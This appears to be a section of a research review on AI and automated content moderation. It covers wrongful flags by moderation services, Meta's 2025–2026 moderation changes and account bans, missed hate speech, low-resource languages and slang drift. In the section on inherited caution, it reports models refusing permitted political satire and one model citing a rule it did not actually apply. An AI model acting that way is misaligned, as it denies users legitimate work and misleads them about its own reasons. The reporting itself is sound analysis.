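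Wrongful flags would be far rarer per 100 posts on a social platform than the table suggests, because most posts there are about everyday topics such as holidays and football. The figures better reflect the experience of people who regularly write about the eight groups, often because they belong to one. Their posts resemble the test texts, so most of the wrongfully removed posts are theirs. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

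To test whether the groups' names were responsible, the team changed only the name in thousands of sentences, for example from a term for straight people to one for gay people. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24. That increase would move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Terms for LGBTQ people in general raised the score by only 0.05, and terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. These changes affected OpenAI's service the least.

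The team also calculated Shapley values, which divide a text's score among its words. The method hides words in different combinations and averages the change each word makes to the score. Suppose a service gives "gay neighbours" a score of 0.40, "gay" alone 0.50, "neighbours" alone 0.10 and a blank text 0.10. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.30 if "neighbours" is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The value of "neighbours" is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores of the phrase and the blank text.

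The words that most raised the scores of wrongly flagged texts included "gay", "muslim" and "christians". In hateful texts that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered the scores. A service that relies on group names and slurs therefore makes both kinds of error, flagging a proud post about gay neighbours and missing a cruel one that contains no such words. Depending on the service, between 19% and 28% of the missed texts examined expressed hate only by implication.

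Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen and recorded the apparent cause of each error:

| Share of each service's wrongful flags | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
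| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed words | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Hateful after all, in the researchers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

These are shares of the errors, and they depend on what the datasets contain. The sample may have included very few reclaimed words, so the zero for Perspective doesn't show that it handles them well. The last row covers texts where the service was probably right and the dataset's label wrong. The coding also involved some guesswork. On texts that the two researchers coded separately, their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

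It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Only Amazon disclosed its type of model, which belongs to the small BERT family. The audit's overview also names PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, and Google's service presumably runs on it. If so, the service with the most wrongful flags was built on a large language model. But all five services score texts against fixed categories, so a website can't add an exception such as "quoting an insult to condemn it is allowed", as it could with policy-as-prompt.

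The models of late 2026 are also much stronger than those of 2024, and the better ones should rarely misclassify a post about dahlias. They still flag permitted speech, as GPT-5.2 did on PluRule, but its error rate there isn't broken down by cause, so it doesn't show whether counterspeech, reclaimed words or dialect remain a particular problem.

### Caution inherited from the underlying model

Developers train general-purpose language models to refuse dangerous requests and take care with sensitive subjects. Some of that caution can carry over when a platform uses these models to judge posts. Suppose a user writes, "The king looks like a startled owl on the new stamps," and the platform's policy permits jokes about leaders. A model that associates jokes about this king with danger might flag the post anyway.

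A test of Class-RAG suggested that a moderation system's caution can be hard to remove. The system readily became stricter when its examples were relabeled as unsafe, but it hardly became more permissive when examples similar to the text it was judging were relabeled as safe.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study of political caution in ten models from six companies. In March 2026, the Board asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about four targets in each of ten places: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or don't enforce them.

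The models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia, so the models weren't adapting to the user's local laws. It also switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. The Board sorted the 13,524 answers to all its questions using a version of CoPE that agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Answers that didn't do the task as asked, such as a limerick without any criticism, counted as refusals.

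The gap appeared only when the Board asked the models to write criticism. When it asked for opinions on the same leaders and governments, they refused 41% of the time for both kinds of place. Local law can't fully explain the gap, because the models also refused unusually often when the subject was Taiwan, where people are free to criticise the government.

Not every model behaves this way. xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote everything the Board requested in this category. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places but 30% of those about restrictive ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, respectively.

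The reasons models gave for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, saying that it couldn't target world leaders and that "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote the flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III every time. A moderation model with the same weakness could remove a post and cite a rule to the user that doesn't exist. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in gpt-oss-safeguard.

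However, the Board tested what models will write, not what platforms remove, so its study isn't evidence that the same reluctance is already causing political posts to disappear. A model might decline to write a flyer about the king and still correctly label someone else's flyer as permitted, because labeling only requires it to compare a text with a policy. Training on a platform's own decisions could also weaken the effect. Muse Spark, which Meta has chosen for moderation, was not among the ten models that the Board tested. The study is a good reason to run a direct test, which would give a model the same joke about ten different kings, along with one policy that permits such jokes, and compare how often it flags each version.

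### Meta's wrongful restrictions in 2026

Several people and groups lost access to their accounts on Meta's platforms in 2026 and blamed the company's AI. By then, Meta was using language models alongside older classifiers, security software and people, so the first step in each case is to establish which of them caused the mistake.

Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception, and later rejected her appeal. The New York Times reported her case and several others in July (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). One of the others involved Athenia Rodney, whose group JuneteenthNY lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over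 the accounts. If the hackers posted the material, the system may have been right about the content, and the mistake was to hold Rodney responsible for it.

A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times had raised. This is plausible in the Hansons' case, because Bloomberg Law reported on March 19 that Meta had only recently started testing tools built on language models. But Constantin reports Roberts's answer only about the bans, so it is unclear what kind of system rejected Hanson's appeal.

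If Meta is right, the Hansons' case is evidence against the tools that language models are replacing, but a language model might still have banned them. Roberts also said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, but that figure doesn't compare them with the software that banned the Hansons.

Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on October 17, during a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. The account was back after roughly 90 minutes, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*.

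Meta apologised after suspending No Kings from Instagram and gave two explanations. That evening, its spokesman Andy Stone said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered an automated system. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, Stone said that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier volume. This "resembled automated bot traffic rather than an ordinary human", as quoted in Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Instagram's engineers traced the suspension to this activity.

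The second explanation fits the facts better, since an account can read a lot while posting very little. If it is correct, someone was using a language model with the account and the security system reacted to the speed of the model's requests, so no system misjudged anything No Kings wrote. The explanation doesn't account for the coalition's other complaint, that posts with its hashtag and posts about early voting seemed restricted across Meta's platforms. Legum also asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings, and Meta did not answer that question.

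The more serious failure may have been the lack of a safeguard. Meta's cross-check programme allows it to require human review before taking severe action against important civic groups. In a statement on October 20, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why No Kings was not in the programme. A human reviewer who looked at the account on the morning of a national protest would probably have understood the burst of activity.

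In Brazil, a dispute over Meta's treatment of political content involved at least three different systems. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the country's electoral court on October 10, two weeks before a runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, the main allegations were that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("future prisoner") into "Flávio future president!!" and that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The Oversight Board also found that Meta had over-enforced its fraud policies against Lula's advertising accounts.

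Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted more than Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. Such a difference would be a reason to suspect bias, but it wouldn't show which system was responsible.

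The translation error removed nothing, so it isn't a moderation error. Of these cases, a language model is most likely to have made the mistake with the advertising accounts, since Meta was already using such models to review advertisements and planned to use them against scams. But this is only a possibility, because the Hansons also lost their accounts under the fraud rules, and Meta says its older tools were responsible for that.

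The evidence is thinnest for the last election case. On October 27, a week before the midterm elections, Instagram suspended an account that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the notice cited "account integrity" and that the account was back by early the next morning. Meta again blamed an error in its automated systems, according to Wallace. The notice refers to "your account, or activity on it", so the trigger may have been unusual behaviour, as with No Kings, rather than anything the campaign said.

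### Attributing an error to a system

These cases show that Meta's automation as a whole can silence a legitimate account at a critical moment, and that people may take hours to fix the error, or weeks if the account's owner isn't famous. None of them shows a language model misreading a permitted post. The type of software makes no difference to a campaign that loses its audience during a rally, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the next error, because a better language model won't help if a traffic monitor suspended the account.

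The best evidence against the newer systems comes from Meta employees, who told the Guardian in November that the AI systems frequently take down posts they shouldn't and that affected users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One said that Meta was trying to "gut all human reviewers", who are essential for nuanced decisions, according to Dupré. Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

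These employees can see decisions that outsiders can't, so their testimony deserves weight. But they describe a language model replacing reviewers at the same time as the number of people correcting mistakes fell. Even if the model makes exactly as many mistakes as the reviewers did, losing half of the people who corrected them will leave more wrongful removals in place, and users will conclude that the model is worse. The accounts contain no error rates that would separate the effects of the two changes. Meta replied that any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are "baseless".

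Outside counts have a similar limitation. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. That is about six times as many per month, but the count doesn't distinguish takedowns by a language model from other takedowns. The rise coincided with both the arrival of the language models and the staff cuts, and more people may have reported their cases as the group became better known.

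Meta could settle much of this with its own records. For each restriction it reverses, it presumably knows which system first flagged the account, which one chose the penalty, and whether a person or a second model checked the decision. It could then publish how often each type of system was at fault. Meta has used language models to give a "second opinion" since 2025, so the data might show that they cause some errors and correct others. The company doesn't report anything this specific. The Oversight Board complains that Meta often cites totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but has no public measure of how well its enforcement works during elections. In an October report that Wallace cites, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, likewise found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

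The lack of detail also makes "technical error" a convenient explanation. In September, Instagram suspended the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Meta said only that the accounts were "disabled by mistake". Some employees who spoke to the Guardian suggested that opaque AI systems can hide contentious decisions. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened with No Kings, Lula or Nixon, but a one-line apology isn't enough to rule it out.

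Brazil's electoral court went furthest in demanding an explanation. It ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally, under threat of a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, and to explain how its AI tool treats content about each of them. Meta responded by listing 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors told the court that Meta still hadn't fully explained the tool. Lula won the runoff on October 25, and by November 3 the court had not decided whether to impose the fine.

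## Why violations are missed

Suppose a platform bans insults about where people come from, and someone comments under a family's holiday photo, "How peaceful this village was before people like you arrived." The comment may stay up because the model misclassifies it as nostalgia. It may also stay up because the platform acts only on scores above 0.9 and the model gave it 0.75, or because the platform has stopped searching for insults and nobody reported this one. A better model would fix the misclassification but do little about the platform's choice of threshold or its decision to stop searching.

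The platform could also change its rule to allow such remarks. Leaving the comment up would then no longer count as a missed violation, though the family would see no difference.

### Hostility without hostile words

The village comment contains no slur, and its most noticeable word is "peaceful". Arkaitz Zubiaga of Queen Mary University of London explains in Al Jazeera's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026) that a system can miss an insult if it gives too much weight to the pleasant opening before it. Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit of five moderation services likewise found that words such as "lucky" lowered the scores of hateful texts.

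Systems also differ in how severely they score the same material. In a 2025 University of Pennsylvania study of seven systems, reported by Al Jazeera, Mistral's moderation service rated many examples close to 1, the maximum, whichever group they targeted. OpenAI's service often gave much lower scores, sometimes less than half those of other systems. A website can compensate for low scores by lowering its threshold, but one that switched from Mistral's service to OpenAI's and kept its old threshold would probably start missing hate speech it used to catch.

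Stronger models seem to handle context better. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* describes experiments that gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts with varying slurs, user demographics and other details. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 people, although some bias linked to demographics and particular words remained. Because the posts varied in their use of slurs, this is probably better evidence about reclaimed words than about insults like the village comment.

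Even a strong model may never receive the village comment, because the inexpensive filter that screens comments first is likely to treat a polite-sounding insult as harmless and not pass it on.

### Meaning split between image and text

A meme usually combines a picture with a few words, and each may be harmless alone. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), a survey by three campaign groups, includes a Facebook user's account of a popular meme. It shows dangling feet in socks in the colours of the transgender flag, with the words "was/were" where a person's pronouns would go. Together, the picture and words suggest that a transgender person is dead. The user reported the meme repeatedly, and each time Meta replied that it didn't break the rules. The account doesn't show whether a model, a reviewer or the policy itself was responsible.

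Some systems would miss this meme because they would read the text "was/were" but never process the picture of the socks. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports that technology companies rely heavily on text such as captions, transcripts and subtitles even when they moderate images and video.

Models that process both a meme's image and its text must still account for what the combination means to the people who see it, which can differ between cultures. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) produced 300 memes in parallel versions in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had people from different cultures label them. On average, labels from two countries matched only 74% of the time, and those from the United States and India matched 67% of the time.

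Bui and colleagues then gave the memes to five models that handle images and text. The models' answers were closest to the American labels, even when the meme and the instructions were in another culture's main language. A model that matched the American labels perfectly would disagree with the Indian ones on a third of the memes. Judged by the Indian labels, some of those disagreements would be missed hate and others wrongful flags.

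Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* that translating memes into English first made the detection of hateful ones worse, presumably because puns and allusions get lost. Newer models probably know more about other cultures than the ones Bui and colleagues tested in 2024. But when two countries label the same content differently, no model can match both, so a global platform has to decide whose reading its policy follows.

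### Harassment spread across many posts

"You are my sweetheart" is harmless if a husband writes it to his wife, but a researcher who works on Tamil told Shahid and colleagues that Indian women receive such comments from strangers as part of wider harassment. Women who had experienced this recognised the pattern when they helped to label data. The researcher expected that the gig workers companies usually hire, who are mostly men, would mark the same comments as harmless.

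Suppose 200 strangers each send a woman the same comment in one day, and a model gives each one a harassment score of 0.05, too low for the platform to remove it. A more accurate model might not change that, because each comment is harmless when judged alone. To detect the harassment, the platform would have to judge messages together, such as all those one person received from strangers that day.

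Meta's prompt template, described earlier, can include an author's recent posts. Those posts could expose a man who writes to hundreds of women, but they wouldn't expose the harassment of one woman by hundreds of men if each wrote to her only once. Wisniak says proponents hope language models can link separate cases, but doesn't present this as a tested result. The benchmarks described so far label individual posts, comments or clips, so they can't be used to measure how much harassment by many senders platforms miss.

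People who want to break the rules also adapt their posts to whatever system a platform uses, which adds to all these misses.

### Languages with little training data

Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text and labelled data for training models, even if it has many speakers. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 experts on automated moderation, most of whom worked on Swahili (about 100 million speakers), Maghrebi Arabic (88 million), Tamil (80 million) or Quechua (8 million). Several had worked at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI. Interviews can explain why errors happen but can't measure how common they are.

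Part of the problem is how models divide words. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual methods choose these pieces by how often sequences of letters occur. This works well for English, which has plenty of data and fairly simple word forms. The Quechua word "rimanqakuma" means "they will definitely speak" and has three meaningful parts: "rima" (speak), "nqa" (future) and "kuma" (emphasis). If a tokenizer cuts the word in the wrong places, the model may not recognize the verb. If the verb were "attack" instead of "speak", the model could miss a threat. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly with a tokenizer based on the language's grammar.

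The labels can be wrong too. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects that they didn't understand. Companies try to match posts with moderators who know the language, but language-detection software often fails on these languages, especially when users mix them with English.

Other problems in the interviews mostly concern older systems. In one example, software that reduces Tamil words to their roots turned a word common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", and the detection model then missed it. Today's large language models don't need this step. The experts had mainly used models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which are far smaller than those of late 2026, so their experience is only indirect evidence about the newest systems.

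The experts also blamed how companies spend their money. Shahid and colleagues cite a report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, home to about 10% of its users. The linguist said that when Quechua researchers contacted Google about building better collections of text, the company proposed that they work as volunteers. Meta, X and Reddit have also restricted outside access to their data, and TikTok offers researchers access only in the United States and Europe. These limits make it harder for people who know these languages to build their own tools.

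### How the same weakness removes permitted posts

A model that performs poorly in a language misses violations and also deletes harmless posts. A Swahili researcher in Kenya told Shahid and colleagues that calling someone "dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, while "fat" is an insult in the United States but can be a compliment in Kenya. Google's Perspective service rated both words by American usage, so it would tend to miss "dawg" as an insult in Kenya and flag "fat" even when it was meant as a compliment.

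An Arabic specialist who had worked at Meta said that models learn to associate "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with terrorism because the Western news articles they are trained on mostly use the phrase in that context. Arabic speakers also use it to express everyday joy and sorrow. Shahid and colleagues cite cases in which platforms removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech and quietly made Arabic posts about Palestine harder to find.

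Having a detection system for one language but not another can cause both wrongful removals and missed violations in the same conflict. On a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now said that platforms had a classifier for hate speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so they removed too much Arabic content and missed hate speech in Hebrew. She also said that during a crisis Meta lowered the confidence it required before acting on Arabic content from 85% to 25%. If those scores were well calibrated, about three in four posts that scored 25% would not have broken the rules. The panel was about language models, but these examples mostly concern older classifiers.

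In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Wisniak said that automated removal by language models was still too risky. Wisniak expects wrongful removals and missed violations to fall mainly on marginalised groups, who attract more abuse and also lose more of their own posts. Wisniak also expects models to do badly in wars and other crises, because their training data contains few similar events.

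Meta's newer systems cover more languages, which could be an improvement, since language models can apply some of what they learn from English to languages for which Meta had no classifier. A platform that begins to enforce its rules in a language it used to ignore will probably miss fewer violations, but it may also remove permitted posts that it never checked before.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

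On January 7, 2025, Meta announced changes that made it more likely to miss some violations, in order to remove fewer permitted posts. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that people should be able to write on its platforms what they could say "on TV or the floor of Congress", as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content every day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks. Even the lower rate means at least 200,000 wrongful removals a day.

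Some posts no longer count as missed violations because Meta rewrote its hate speech policy, which it renamed "Hateful Conduct". According to Fortune (2025), the new version allowed more "insulting language" about immigrants and transgender people. Sherman and colleagues add that it explicitly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

Another of the January changes was to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. This works only if the people who see a violation object to it. If someone posts an insult about immigrants in a group whose members all agree with it, perhaps nobody will report it. Meta said it would still look for bullying and similar content to hide it from teenagers.

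Meta began to require more confidence before removing content. It raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review, and turned off systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. Kaplan also said that language models now gave a second opinion on some content "before we take enforcement actions". A language model used this way can prevent a wrongful removal or wrongly leave a violation up, but it can't find a violation that the earlier system missed.

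### Removals, mistakes and prevalence since then

Meta removed about 80% fewer hateful posts after the changes. According to Al Jazeera, it removed 7.4 million from Instagram and 5.8 million from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024, and 1.3 million from each a year later.

Fewer wrongful removals can explain only part of this decline in hate speech removals. If 20% of them were wrong in late 2024, the upper end of Meta's overall estimate, and none were wrong a year later, correct removals would still have fallen from about 10.6 million to 2.6 million. The error rate for hate speech may have been higher than average, and people may have posted less of it. But the more likely explanation is that Meta now permits many posts it used to remove and no longer finds many that it still forbids.

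Meta reported that it had halved moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes less will inevitably make fewer wrongful removals. Social Media Today also noted that Meta's action against bullying had dropped steeply and that Meta was finding a smaller share of bullying before users reported it.

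Precision is a better test because removing less of everything doesn't by itself improve it. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies that 80 to 90% of removals were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta put its global precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta.

Meta's accuracy improved, but by less than the 75% fall in mistakes suggests. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 20% to 10% and the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by half. For mistakes to fall by 75%, Meta would also have to halve its removals. The comparison is rough, because the 75% figure covers only the United States and the 20% and 10% figures are global, but it suggests that Meta became more accurate and also removed much less.

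The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. It rose again in the third quarter. A Meta spokesman said the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more:

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
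|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure for mid-2026 is about three times the one for late 2024, but part of the rise in 2025 came from reviewers labelling the samples differently, so users did not necessarily see three times as much. The clearest evidence of a trade-off is Meta's own explanation for the second quarter of 2025, which said that its efforts to reduce mistakes had increased violent content. Meta then took steps to counter the increase.

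Meta measures the prevalence of hateful conduct against its current policy. If 100 posts broke the old rule and the new one permits 40 of them, Meta now counts 60 violations. Stable prevalence is therefore weaker evidence than it would be under a fixed policy, because users could be seeing more of what the old policy banned.

### Users' reports and outside counts

Sherman and colleagues surveyed 7,032 users of Meta's platforms in 86 countries after the changes. Of these, 72% said that harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, and 23% had noticed no change. Most (77%) felt less safe expressing themselves. One respondent had reported at least ten comments that incited violence against LGBTQ people. Facebook replied in less than a minute that it had found nothing wrong, which suggests that software handled the reports.

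The survey can't show how common these experiences are. The campaign groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, so many of them probably already opposed Meta's changes. The report says its results are "not generalizable" to all users. The survey is more useful as a collection of experiences that a global average can hide, since a rise in abuse against a small group hardly affects prevalence across the whole platform.

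A later study counted comments instead of asking for opinions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the main results:

| Type of comment | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats against lawmakers | 1,800 | 7,600 |
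| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |
| Threats against President Trump | 800 | 1,900 |

GPT models labelled the comments with an accuracy of about 79%, so the counts are approximate. But labelling errors alone probably wouldn't produce a fourfold rise unless the models became much worse at judging the later comments. A bigger problem is that the period after the changes was also the start of Trump's second term, when more people may have written to members of Congress and may have been angrier. The study is good evidence that politicians received more abuse on Facebook, but weaker evidence that Meta's changes caused all of the increase.

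The study's finding about threats can be true even if, as Meta replied, hateful conduct did not become more prevalent in 2025. Comments to members of Congress are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and Meta covers threats and hateful conduct under different policies. Threats are also separate from violent and graphic content, so the rise in that category doesn't confirm the study's finding.

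Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. In *Letter to Meta* (December 2025), Senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich wrote that their staff had found many blatantly antisemitic posts that users had reported. Meta had reviewed the posts twice, each time concluding that they didn't break its rules. The senators asked Meta to confirm that its policy on antisemitism had not changed in January. If the policy hadn't changed, the reviews were wrong, but the letter doesn't show whether people or software carried them out.

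### Separating out the effect of language models

Neither Meta's figures nor the outside studies show whether language models made Meta miss more violations, because Meta changed its policy, searches, thresholds and use of language models at about the same time. Ordinary software faults also affected the figures. A bug reduced Facebook's action against organised hate in early 2025, and another more than doubled wrongful removals for a short time late that year, according to Meta.

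Language models may have increased or reduced the number of missed violations. When a model wrongly clears a violating post from the queue for human review, the post stays up. But Meta also uses language models to find violations. Meta reports that in early tests they caught more than twice as much content soliciting sex as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

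The figures for 2026 are no easier to interpret, although language models were by then doing much more of the moderation. Meta credits them with reducing nudity on Facebook, but attributes a rise in violent content over the same period to real-world events. Both explanations may be right, but outsiders can't check either from the published averages. Meta also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so later changes in the figures could reflect the new method as well as what users saw.

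## When slang and meanings change

People keep inventing words and giving old ones new meanings, which is one cause of policy drift. A language model that judges posts well today can therefore do worse next year, even if the platform changes neither the model nor the policy.

### New words and new meanings

"Rizz" is a recent word for charm, so "He has zero rizz" is a mild insult. If a platform bans insults, a model that has never encountered the word will probably miss the violation. An unfamiliar word can also lead to a wrongful removal if the model mistakes it for a code. In Chinese chats, "886" means "bye-bye" because the digits sound like the phrase in Mandarin, but without information about this usage, a model might classify it as part of a drug dealer's phone number.

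"Gammon" is a kind of ham that became a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a word whose meaning has shifted. "What a gammon!" used to be praise for the cook, but under a photo of a politician it is now probably abuse. A model that has learned only the older meaning will miss the insult. When a word becomes friendlier, as reclaimed words do, relying on the older meaning causes wrongful removals. "You ate that up" is now praise for a performance, but a model could read it as a remark about someone's appetite.

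New words and new meanings affect a model's error rate in different ways:

error rate = sum over all posts of (how common the post is × the chance that the verdict on it is wrong)

New words make posts that are unfamiliar to the model more common. Suppose a model is right about 95% of ordinary comments and 60% of comments with new slang. If the share of comments with new slang rises from 2% to 10%, its accuracy falls from 94.3% to 91.5%. New meanings can raise the error rate even if people post the same sentences as before, because the correct verdict on those sentences has changed. A platform can detect new words by tracking word counts, but these may not reveal that an existing word has a new meaning.

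### Why a language model lags behind

A language model learns from text that ends at a fixed date, its training cutoff. GPT-5's training text ends in September 2024, but OpenAI released the model in August 2025. A platform still using it a year later would be relying on knowledge of the language that was almost two years old.

New words are also rare in text from before the cutoff. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on Korean words that came into use from 2020 onwards. Words that were at most a year old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents in the researchers' collection, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. When an old word gains a new meaning, its older uses also outnumber the newer ones. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) found that models tended to define such words literally.

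Some words take on a new meaning within only one group. Suppose members of a birdwatching club call anyone who scares off the birds "a Labrador". Nobody outside the club uses the word this way, and the model's training data contains many examples of it as the name of a dog. The model will probably classify "Lovely morning, apart from the Labrador in the red coat" as harmless.

Much larger communities use words that a strong general model doesn't know. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could define 4,759 Chinese internet expressions. GPT-5.1 got 51% right, and Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, got 68%. The gap was wider for abbreviations of Chinese words spelled in Latin letters, such as "yyds" ("forever legendary"), where the scores were 47% and 77%.

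### What a model can infer from context

A keyword list can't distinguish "gammon" the insult from gammon the ham, but a language model can use the rest of the sentence. In "The gammon at table four shouted at the waiter again", it can infer from "shouted" that "gammon" means a person.

Models are good at this kind of inference when the context is informative. Zhao and colleagues tested old words with new meanings by showing each model four sentences with the same word and asking which one used the new sense. One word literally means "fish farming" but now also refers to keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 96% of the time, although it could define only 55% of these words. Moderation is harder because nobody tells the model that a word has a second meaning or provides three ordinary uses for comparison.

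In KoAGE, the commercial models correctly defined 11% of words newer than their cutoffs when given only the word, and 31% when also given one sentence that used it. When they had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, they were right 83% of the time. A moderation model only needs to understand a word well enough to tell whether it is hostile, not define it exactly, so its success rate could fall between 31% and 83%.

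Context also helps with words that people disguise to get past moderation. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky between October 2025 and May 2026. In one post, a left-arrow emoji next to "deew" shows that the word should be read backwards, as "weed". With four examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 correctly judged whether a post contained coded language 79%, 82% and 80% of the time. Two conventional classifiers were right on only 68% of posts whose keywords were absent from their training data.

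These scores are for detecting disguised language, which often breaks no rule. People also use it to discuss sensitive subjects without triggering a filter, so a platform that removed every post containing it would silence many of these people.

### The language of Generation Alpha

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested whether language models and adults understand the online language of people born from 2010 onwards. Lead author Manisha Mehta belongs to that generation and was in middle school at the time. The researchers collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, then used them to test four language models, 12 professional moderators, 18 parents and 24 users aged 11 to 14.

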